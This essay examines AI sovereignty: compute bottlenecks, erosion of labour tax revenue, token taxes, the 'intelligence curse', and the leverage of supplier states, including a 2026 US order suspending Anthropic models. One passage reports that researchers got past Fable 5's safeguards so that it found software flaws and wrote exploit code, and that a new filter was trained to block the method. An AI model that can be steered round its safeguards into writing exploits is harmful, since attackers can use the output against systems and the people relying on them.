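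In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how a country's scarcest resource limits its AI. Growth in computing increases the demand for chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, and each takes a different amount of time to supply. A shortage of electricity or cooling water can therefore halt AI growth even in a state with plenty of chips. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without measured quantities, so it cannot show which shortage will come first, but it does explain why the number of chips a state has is an incomplete measure of its power.

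Cheap energy gives a state only a limited advantage in attracting computing. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) compares 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing computing differs by only 12–20%, because chips are the largest expense and have a world price. Small differences in regulation, access to finance and trust can cancel out the benefit of cheap power. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) also lists trusted institutions among the things that may stay scarce after AI makes expertise abundant. A state can have good courts and stable rules without a large population.

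Territory matters because data centres are targets. Clancy and Naugle compare them to airfields, which give a country military power but are fixed in place where an enemy can hit them, and note that Iran has targeted data centres with drones. A large country can spread its data centres out and build them far from hostile borders. Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, has about 23 million people and cannot do either. Its chip factories give it bargaining power that few places of its size have, but they are within reach of Chinese missiles.

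Factories, power stations and land are advantages of large states, but a state does not necessarily need a large population to have them. Canada has far more land and energy than Bangladesh, with less than a quarter of its people.

A state still needs people for their skills. Ding argues that power comes from spreading technology widely, which favours countries with many competent engineers. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect chips to displace population as a source of power, want the United States to make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. China's advantage in numbers is likely to shrink in any case. Benzell and colleagues use projections in which China's population aged 25 to 54 falls from 660 million in 2017 to 170 million in 2100, while the American population in that age group rises from 133 million to 147 million.

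## What happens to tax revenue and to the state's need for its citizens?

A large workforce also pays large taxes. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI replaces workers, a user state could lose the tax on their wages, while part of the money that used to pay those wages goes to a foreign company that it can barely tax. A supplier state could have the opposite problem, collecting so much from AI companies that its government no longer needs its citizens to work.

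### The tax on one job

Suppose that an employee in a user state costs a company 50,000 a year, and the state receives 20,000 of that in income tax and social contributions. A foreign AI service then does the job for 10,000. The company saves 40,000 and pays 25% tax on the extra profit, so the state receives 10,000, half of what it had before. If the supplier charges 40,000, the company saves only 10,000 and the state receives 2,500. In general:

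revenue after replacement = 25% × (50,000 − price of the AI)

A state that takes 40% of the cost of a job and 25% of profits collects 20,000 from a job that costs 50,000. If free AI replaced the worker, the company's profit would rise by 50,000 and the state would collect only 12,500 of it. If the AI cost 10,000, the state would have to tax the extra profit at 50% to recover its 20,000. If the AI cost 40,000, no profit tax could recover the 20,000, because the extra profit would be only 10,000.

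The result also depends on what happens to the worker and whether the company keeps the savings. The table assumes that the state also takes 40% of the cost of any new job.

| What happens next | State receives if the AI costs 10,000 | State receives if the AI costs 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The worker finds no new job | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| The worker finds no new job and draws a benefit of 10,000 | 0 | −7,500 |
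| The worker finds a job that costs half as much | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| The worker finds a job that costs the same | 30,000 | 22,500 |
| Competition turns the whole saving into lower prices, and no new work follows | 0 | 0 |
| Customers spend that saving on new work at home | 16,000 | 4,000 |

A state gains if displaced workers quickly find equally good jobs, because the economy then has the output of both the old job and the new one. Most states tax low wages at lower rates, so a worker who has to accept half the pay would bring in less tax than the table shows.

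Value-added tax (VAT), which consumers pay on what they buy, does not make up for the lost tax revenue when prices fall. Customers pay less VAT on the cheaper product but more on what they buy with the savings, while the worker who lost the job spends less and so pays less VAT.

When the state is the employer, the tax it loses by replacing a worker with AI can exceed the saving. A ministry that replaces a clerk costing 50,000 with an AI service costing 40,000 will report a saving of 10,000. But 20,000 of the clerk's cost came back to the treasury as tax, so the clerk's net cost to the government was 30,000. Unless the clerk finds other work, the government as a whole is 10,000 worse off.

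### From one job to a national budget

Price and Suresh (2026) simulated similar choices for the US federal government in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research institute RAND. They varied whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only what the service costs to run. With monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. If AI is cheap, newcomers can undercut existing companies, and profits and prices may both fall, which would reduce tax receipts further. Even if displaced workers found similar jobs, Price and Suresh expect revenue to fall as much as in a recession, presumably because people pay little tax while they look for work.

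By one estimate, 84% of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. This is somewhat too high because it counts all personal income tax, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that about a fifth of that tax comes from business and investment income.

Most AI suppliers are in the United States. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under six scenarios. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the best scenario and up to 15% lower in the worst. Subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers raises the largest loss to 28%. The paper does not present these figures as predictions, and countries with different tax systems could do much better or worse.

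Higher taxes on the remaining wages could make up only part of such a loss. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum tax revenue falls from 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income to about 10% when it receives 90%.

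Governments have not yet had to face this, because AI has hardly reduced total employment. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes the American economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who doubts that AI will displace workers faster than governments can handle and sees no reason why taxes on income and consumption should stop working. For a user state, that depends on whether it can tax the income.

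### Why user states struggle to tax foreign suppliers

Since 1928, tax treaties have let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has enough of a physical presence there, such as an office or a branch. In *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) explain how this rule leaves out services sold over the internet. An AI supplier could replace thousands of accountants in a country where it has no physical presence, and a treaty with this rule would stop that country from taxing the supplier's profits.

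The local customer also deducts the supplier's fee from its own taxable profit, so the state in the example has little left to tax. The supplier's home state may not collect the tax either. Between 21% and 31% of countries' digital service imports come through seven jurisdictions, including Ireland, that add relatively little of the value of the IT services they export.

VAT is the easiest tax to collect from abroad. More than 60 countries require foreign sellers of online services to register and pay it. But VAT is meant to fall on consumers, so most businesses can claim it back. At a rate of 20%, the company in the example would owe 8,000 on a service costing 40,000 and then reclaim all of it. The state keeps the money only from buyers that cannot reclaim it, such as many banks and schools.

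Some countries have introduced digital services taxes, which take a percentage of a company's revenue from particular services, usually online advertising and marketplaces. Britain charges 2%. On an AI service costing 40,000, that would raise 800, but the state in the example is short by 17,500. It would have to charge about 44% to close the gap, and the supplier might raise its price in response. Google already adds 2% to advertising bills in Britain. Before France adopted its tax, an impact assessment written in the style of an official one estimated that consumers would bear about 55% of the burden, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies 5%. In most countries that have these taxes, they raise less than 0.1% of total tax revenue.

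Withholding taxes suit AI better, because the local customer holds back part of the payment and pays it to the government. But many tax treaties restrict or forbid these taxes. In 2021 the United Nations added a clause to its model treaty that allows such a tax on automated digital services and recommends a rate of 3–4%. That would raise 1,200 to 1,600 in the example, but no treaty in force includes the clause yet.

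India, Colombia and several other countries have passed laws that treat large sales to local customers as a taxable presence. These laws let a country tax a foreign company's profit but don't determine how much of that profit it can tax. The usual rules assign profit to the places where a company has staff, assets and risks, so a company with none of these in Colombia may have almost no taxable profit there.

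A 2021 international agreement was supposed to give countries a share of the profits that the largest multinationals make from their markets, but it has stalled. It would have covered less than 2% of global profits. Negotiators at the United Nations are due to send a new draft on cross-border services to the General Assembly in 2027. The United States has shown little interest in extending talks on taxing the digital economy to AI, which one American official thinks would be a mistake (Moses, 2026, *AI Not Ripe For Int'l Tax Discussions, US Official Says*). Recent American trade agreements also commit the other country not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies.

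Hebous and colleagues recommend that countries rely more on taxing consumption where it takes place, which is probably the best option available to a user state. The VAT on a finished product is the same whether a person or a machine made it, and the government can collect it without finding out where the AI supplier earned its profit. But VAT revenue depends on how much people spend, and local people have less to spend if a foreign supplier receives 40,000 that used to go mostly to a local worker. The tax scholar Bogenschneider, quoted in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, argues that revenue from VAT and sales taxes will shrink too, because only humans pay them.

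### Taxing tokens

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models. Irwin and colleagues would set it as a percentage of the bill, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. The money would go to the customer's country, even if that country had no AI companies or data centres of its own.

Politicians have begun to take up the idea of taxing AI tokens. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US proposal to spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care if AI causes mass unemployment. *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026) reports a similar suggestion in Britain, a user state. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax alongside options such as taxes on data centres, chips and robotaxis.

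The proposal's biggest weakness is that it would miss most of the companies that replace workers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales from one business to another, and so would Korinek and Lockwood. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into their analysis.) Both papers have a good reason, since a tax on what businesses buy builds up at each stage of production and discourages investment. But the exemption would also cover the employer in the example. A company could replace its accounts department without paying the tax, even though a person who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay it. Even without the exemption, a 10% tax on a service costing 10,000 would raise only 1,000.

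Tokens are also hard to count. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, some languages need more than others, and models use hidden tokens while they reason. A supplier could also report fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues suggest having cloud companies check suppliers' counts. If that fails, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself, the only one of these methods that would work today. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, ordinary invoice checks might be enough, although suppliers could hide the price of AI by bundling it with other services.

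A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips buys no tokens and so escapes the tax. Irwin and colleagues want to close this gap by monitoring advanced chips. A user state might prefer to leave it open, because the company then pays no foreign supplier for the model and has more profit that the state can tax.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a token tax could reduce inequality at first, but in the long run would be the least effective of the policies they compare. In their model, AI software becomes abundant, and the income goes to the owners of scarcer hardware such as chips and robots. They favour taxing that hardware or giving every citizen a share in it. A user state can tax the robots and data centres inside its borders, but not the chips abroad that do most of its work.

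*Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (Hebous and Klemm, 2026) argues against taxes aimed at AI and for taxing economic rents, meaning profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. This is easier for a supplier state, where more of those profits arise. A user state would first need international rules that governments have failed to agree on. Until then, a token tax could raise a little revenue on top of VAT, but far too little to replace the tax on wages.

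### Who keeps the gain from AI?

A user state's losses depend heavily on what the supplier charges. Forethought, a research organisation, describes an optimistic case where most of the gain stays with users. AI has to be combined with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands before it creates much value, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies may also lower prices. Forethought adds that suppliers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gain, but gives no evidence for this.

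William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. But that is an average across an economy in which rivals could eventually copy most inventions. Suppliers that are hard to copy do better. Nvidia's gross profit, for example, was about three-quarters of its revenue in its 2025 financial year.

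How much an AI supplier can charge depends largely on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If an open-weight model could do the job in the example for 12,000, a supplier could charge 40,000 only if its model were worth at least 28,000 more to the company. Because open models soon catch up, a premium that large seems unlikely to last for routine work. It might last for work where small differences in quality are worth a lot, such as research or legal disputes.

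Forethought's point about complements weakens as AI improves, because physical labour and expert knowledge give a country bargaining power only while AI cannot replace them. Factories, land and brands would keep their value for longer, but they have far fewer owners than labour does.

A low price also does not guarantee a small loss. If the AI costs almost nothing to run, a supplier that charges 10,000 for a job worth 50,000 keeps 20% of the saving. Levy Yeyati calculated that AI in Brazil's local services would start to reduce the real value the country adds once the supplier's share reached about 15%.

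Even if users keep most of the gain, their government may not collect much of it in tax. Ieong and colleagues point out that gains escape tax when consumers receive them as lower prices or free services. A country could therefore become richer while its government ran short of money. Parliament could make up the shortfall by raising VAT, because the money would still be in the country. But when the supplier charges 40,000, most of the money goes abroad, and changing domestic tax rates cannot bring it back.

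### The intelligence curse

A supplier state can tax both the company that uses AI and the company that provides it. If AI costs almost nothing to run, the two companies together make 50,000 more profit for each domestic job they replace, and the state receives 12,500 of it, less than the 20,000 it received from the worker. But if the supplier charges foreign customers 40,000 for each job its AI replaces, the state receives up to another 10,000 per job, provided that the supplier does not move its profits elsewhere. With enough foreign customers, taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.

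Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the possible result the "intelligence curse". They argue that governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI provides the revenue, educating people no longer brings a return. People without earnings also have less power to demand schools or benefits, since they cannot threaten to strike and have little money to spend on politics. This could happen even without cruel rulers, because a government that kept spending on its people might fall behind rivals that put the same money into AI.

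The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and be governed worse. Many of them are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource and tax their people's work very little.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about tax and extends it to security and law. Every government so far has needed people to staff its army and police, so it could not treat them or their families too badly, and soldiers could refuse orders. In August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons could remove this check. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they started.

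People also write, interpret and enforce the law, and officials often use their own judgement when applying it. If AI took over much of this work, laws could become too complex for citizens to understand or challenge without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in such a state but matter less. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones require, and they would lose less by ignoring voters.

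No government is close to this position. All corporate taxes together made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that democratic institutions could break once production and military power no longer depend on population, but presents this as an extreme outcome rather than a forecast.

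The tax argument does not apply to user states. Their governments would still depend on taxing citizens, who would have less to pay with. The arguments about soldiers and law apply to any state that can obtain the technology.

### What oil states show

Oil-rich countries are less democratic on average, but many of them were undemocratic before they found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods, some of them from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become less democratic in the long run as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If anything, greater reliance went with more democracy.

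Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's harmful effect on democracy appears in the same data after the 1970s, once nationalisation had given governments oil income they could use to stay in power. If Andersen and Ross are right, income from a resource weakens democracy only when the government controls it. A supplier state that taxed its AI companies lightly would then still depend on its citizens for revenue, although the companies might become very powerful.

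A country's institutions before it becomes rich also seem to matter. The economists Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states with relatively strong democracies did not.

Norway, the best-known example, is good evidence that a democracy can manage a very large windfall. It had a stable democracy and a capable, largely honest civil service when companies found oil there in 1969. The government saves its oil income in a fund now worth over $300,000 per person, and a fiscal rule limits how much it can spend each year. But oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its experience cannot show how a democracy would behave if it needed none of these things.

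Some rulers without democratic institutions have also shared their oil wealth. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolt much less threatening, which would give rulers less reason to spend on welfare.

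AI could also make rulers less dependent on their people than oil does. Oil states still employ soldiers, police and clerks, whom AI might replace. Oil also runs out or loses value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. But a government can seize an oilfield and hire engineers to run it, whereas an AI company can move some of its staff and profits abroad. That would limit how much a supplier state could collect.

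### Would votes still count?

People whose work nobody needs can still have political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. A democracy can also survive without taxing wages. Alaska abolished its state income tax in 1980, after oil money began to arrive, and still holds competitive elections, but it is part of a larger country whose constitution and courts protect those elections.

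Attempts to overturn the result of an election show how much a government depends on its citizens' work. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the head of a new German government. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up within five days. If machines had run the power stations, the ministries and the bank, the outcome would have depended on who controlled the machines.

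Pensioners are safer than a whole population without work would be, because other people can still strike or disobey orders on their behalf. If nobody could, voters would have to rely on courts and legislatures with practical control over the state's AI systems. A court ruling against a president would have little effect if only the president could give the systems orders.

Owning capital might give citizens some independence. Growiec and colleagues discuss "universal basic capital", which would give everyone an equal share in the income from capital, including chips and robots. They would not let people sell their shares, since ownership could otherwise become concentrated again. Citizens would then have an income that did not depend on a job or on each year's budget. But the shares would still depend on the law, and a legislature could abolish them as easily as it created them.

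Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass new taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to do so. The evidence from oil also supports acting early. Norway created its oil fund by law in 1990, six years before it made the first deposit.

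## Can a supplier state turn dependence on its AI into political leverage?

In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two best models, and the company shut both down for everyone. A supplier state can clearly cut off its AI, but whether it can use that power to change another government's behaviour is harder to establish. A threat is likely to work only if a cutoff would hurt the user state badly and the supplier much less.

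### Theories of dependence and power

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) partly to explain how Nazi Germany gained its hold over south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany supplied 52% of Bulgaria's imports and bought 59% of its exports, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1% of Germany's trade. If either government had stopped the trade, it would have wrecked Bulgaria's economy and barely affected Germany's. Hirschman argued that a state depends more on a partner when it gains more from the trade, when replacing the partner would take longer and hurt more, and when powerful groups at home depend on the trade for their income. Such groups press their government to stay on good terms with the partner. Banks and software companies that have built their business on an American AI model might do the same if their government quarrelled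 with Washington.

Hirschman criticised his own theory in 1978. Dependence is a constant concern for a small country, but only one of many concerns for the large country it depends on. The small country may therefore work much harder to escape than the large one works to prevent it.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye define *sensitivity* as how much a state suffers from an outside change before it has had time to change its policies, and *vulnerability* as how much it still suffers afterwards. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one of them can switch to its own oil at a moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Vulnerability is the better guide to leverage, because a state that can soon find a substitute has little reason to give in.

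Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, was more interested in power that needs no threat. Her *States and Markets* (1988) distinguishes *relational power*, direct influence over another actor's choices, from *structural power*, the ability to shape the arrangements within which everyone else has to act. She located structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. A supplier of AI labour would have some structural power in both production and knowledge, because it decides what its models will do, for whom and at what price.

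In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can deliberately use this kind of position. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

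AI companies could be hubs of both kinds. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and an American court or agency might be able to demand some of it. The United States also has more direct authority over Anthropic than it ever had over a company in Belgium.

### Measuring the leverage

Hirschman's and Keohane and Nye's arguments suggest a simple measure of what a user state would lose:

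user's loss = share of work done by foreign AI × quality lost by switching × years to recover

The result is a fraction of one year's output. "Quality" covers everything that gets worse when the state switches to its next-best option, including speed and reliability.

| Share of work done by foreign AI | Quality lost | Time to recover | Loss, as a share of annual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1 year | 0.2% |
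| 30% | 10% | 1 year | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 3 months | 0.75% |
| 30% | 100% | 1 month | 2.5% |

Losing 0.2% of output would annoy a government, but losing 3% would be close to the fall in rich countries' output in the 2009 recession. Having no substitute for one month would reduce output almost as much as having a slightly worse one for a year.

The formula applies when quality stays low and then recovers all at once. If quality recovers steadily, the loss is about half as large. But the formula leaves out bottlenecks, which can make the loss much larger. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and nobody moves from one task to another, a 10% loss of quality in 30% of the work lowers output by 3.2%, close to the formula's 3%. A 50% loss of quality lowers output by 23%, compared with 15% from the formula.

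The supplier loses something too:

supplier's loss = sales lost − what the freed chips earn elsewhere + future sales lost through distrust

Suppose a user state with an output of $2 trillion relies on foreign AI for 30% of its work and pays $60 billion a year for it. If it loses access for a year, and the substitute costs the same to run but does the work 10% worse, the user state loses $60 billion, or 3% of its output. The supplier loses $60 billion in sales. If it can resell two-thirds of the computing, its loss falls to $20 billion, less than 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy. As a share of output, the user state loses about 45 times as much as the supplier state.

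An AI company that loses a customer can use the freed chips to serve others, who may already be waiting. A software company in the same position saves almost nothing, because one more copy costs almost nothing to make. The analyst Anton Leicht made this point in a February 2026 essay, arguing that a shortage of computing could make it attractive to supply foreigners with less.

A supplier that cuts off one country could lose far more from other countries' distrust than from the lost sales. If it earns $1 trillion a year from those other countries and they respond by buying 10% less, it loses another $100 billion a year. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, whose valuations depend on customers around the world adopting their best models.

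### The suspension of June 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic said it would extend access to Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government cut those countries off (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive work. The US government's directive reached the company on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality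 in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers. Its older models remained available.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, but the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

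The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

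Allied politicians reacted within days. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The European Commission warned the United States not to discriminate against its partners. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, then called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

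On 17 June, leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in Evian, France. In talks led by French President Emmanuel Macron, they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)).

The restrictions soon affected a second company. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that there were about 20 and that the government approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this more mildly, saying the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also said this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from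 users and "global partners who need them".

That same day the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

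### How much leverage did the suspension reveal?

The episode shows that the United States has the legal power to cut off access to a commercial AI model worldwide, and that it can do so quickly. It used one unpublished letter, without a vote or court hearing, and no allied government has described receiving notice. Users in allied countries lost access too, including those in Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

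The episode is much weaker evidence of political leverage. Nobody has reported that Washington demanded anything from a foreign government. The commitments that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed when he lifted the controls all came from Anthropic, which promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). Americans, including the researchers who were testing Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, also lost access to the models.

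The suspension also could not have done much economic damage. The public had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so businesses had not had time to lay off staff or forget how they worked before. The models were unavailable for about 19 days. Even if they had been doing 30% of a country's work, and switching to an older model had reduced the quality of that work by 10%, the country would have lost about 0.16% of a year's output (0.3 × 0.1 × 19 ÷ 365). In Keohane and Nye's terms, the allies were sensitive to the suspension but hardly vulnerable to it, because they could fall back on older models.

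A later shutdown might do less harm to the supplier state. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If AI companies start verifying customers' identities, for security or to stop rivals copying their models, the government could cut off one country and leave everyone else connected, which would remove the strongest domestic objection to a shutdown.

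The episode shows Strange's structural power more clearly than it shows a threat. To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users everywhere now have a slightly more restrictive product because of a negotiation between an American company and the American government, and no foreign government had to agree to the change.

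It is hard to tell whether the suspension changed allied policy. In late June, while the controls were still in force, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A government worried about losing access to AI might well join, but so might one that wanted a reliable supply of chips. The Commission said its legislation was "not up for negotiation" in its technology talks with Washington. If Europe was under pressure to weaken its AI rules, it had not done so by then.

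### Pressure without a shutdown

A month before the order, Anton Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would become scarce for three reasons that reinforce one another. First, companies hold back dangerous models until defenders have had time to prepare, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos. Second, companies lack the chips to serve everyone. A given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but the best available model keeps getting more expensive to run, so serving a new foreign customer takes computing power away from someone else. Third, once the US government has a formal role in deciding who gets a model, it may use that role for purposes unrelated to security.

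Leicht expects access to new models to widen in stages. American security agencies would get them first, then trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, then firms that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would wait a few months and might not get enough tokens to use the model well. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 began similarly, but the company soon made the model generally available.

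Quietly restricting access to AI would probably be a better political tool than cutting it off. Leicht's February essay distinguishes between raising prices, supplying less than customers want and cutting them off. He calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the supplier state's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. A supplier that gave a country fewer tokens, or made it wait longer for each model, would risk far less and could blame a shortage of chips. The country might suspect that dropping a digital tax would improve its access, but it could not prove this.

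The summary of the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests that a supplier might ask for land, a military base or a resource. The Trump administration has already demanded that Denmark give up Greenland, though not in return for AI. Leicht argues that this administration habitually links unrelated issues, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to win a trade dispute. That is a reason to expect it to use AI in the same way, but no known case has yet involved AI.

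Leicht also thinks that even a small disadvantage in AI could cause large losses. In high-frequency trading, firms pay huge sums to be microseconds faster, because the slower firm loses the trade. If more markets worked like that, a country whose AI was 10% worse could lose far more than 10% of its sales, and the simple measure of leverage would be much too low. This seems plausible in trading and cyber defence, but less so for a hospital's billing or a city's planning office, which do not lose their work to a foreign rival with a better model. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford whom Nolan interviewed, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race.

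### Open-weight models as a fallback

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An open model could therefore replace an American one for most office work sooner than it could for defending a power grid.

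If a country has to fall back on an open model that is months behind the best one, how much it loses depends on how quickly it hands new work to AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 15.8% of projects in July to 41.3% in November. If open models lag by three or four months on such projects too, a country that had to fall back on one in November would have lost more than half of the projects the best model could do, but almost none of the work that models could already do in July. A country that waits six months before it relies on a new ability would have an open substitute for most of the work it had given to AI.

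The gap also roughly limits how long recovery takes. If open models stay three months behind, the country can regain the quality it had before the cut-off in about three months. If foreign AI did 30% of the work and the cut-off reduced its quality by 10%, the damage would be at most 0.75% of a year's output. The country would still be three months behind its rivals, which could hurt its exporters for longer.

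Both calculations assume that the country has enough chips. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's token use implies that eight hours of a programmer's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. A country with 20 million workers, slightly fewer than Spain has, would need 0.3 to 3.2 trillion tokens a day to have AI do 2% of its work, and 5 to 48 trillion to have it do 30%. OpenAI's entire output in October 2025 was about 19 trillion. Models have since become more efficient, but the country would still need data centres on the scale of a leading AI company's, and it could not build them in three months.

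A government that rented chips would depend on the company that owns them. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a government that ran a Chinese model in an American company's data centre could lose access to it through another letter from the Commerce Department. For a user state with little computing power of its own, open-weight models therefore protect a few essential services, such as hospitals and tax offices, much better than they protect the whole economy.

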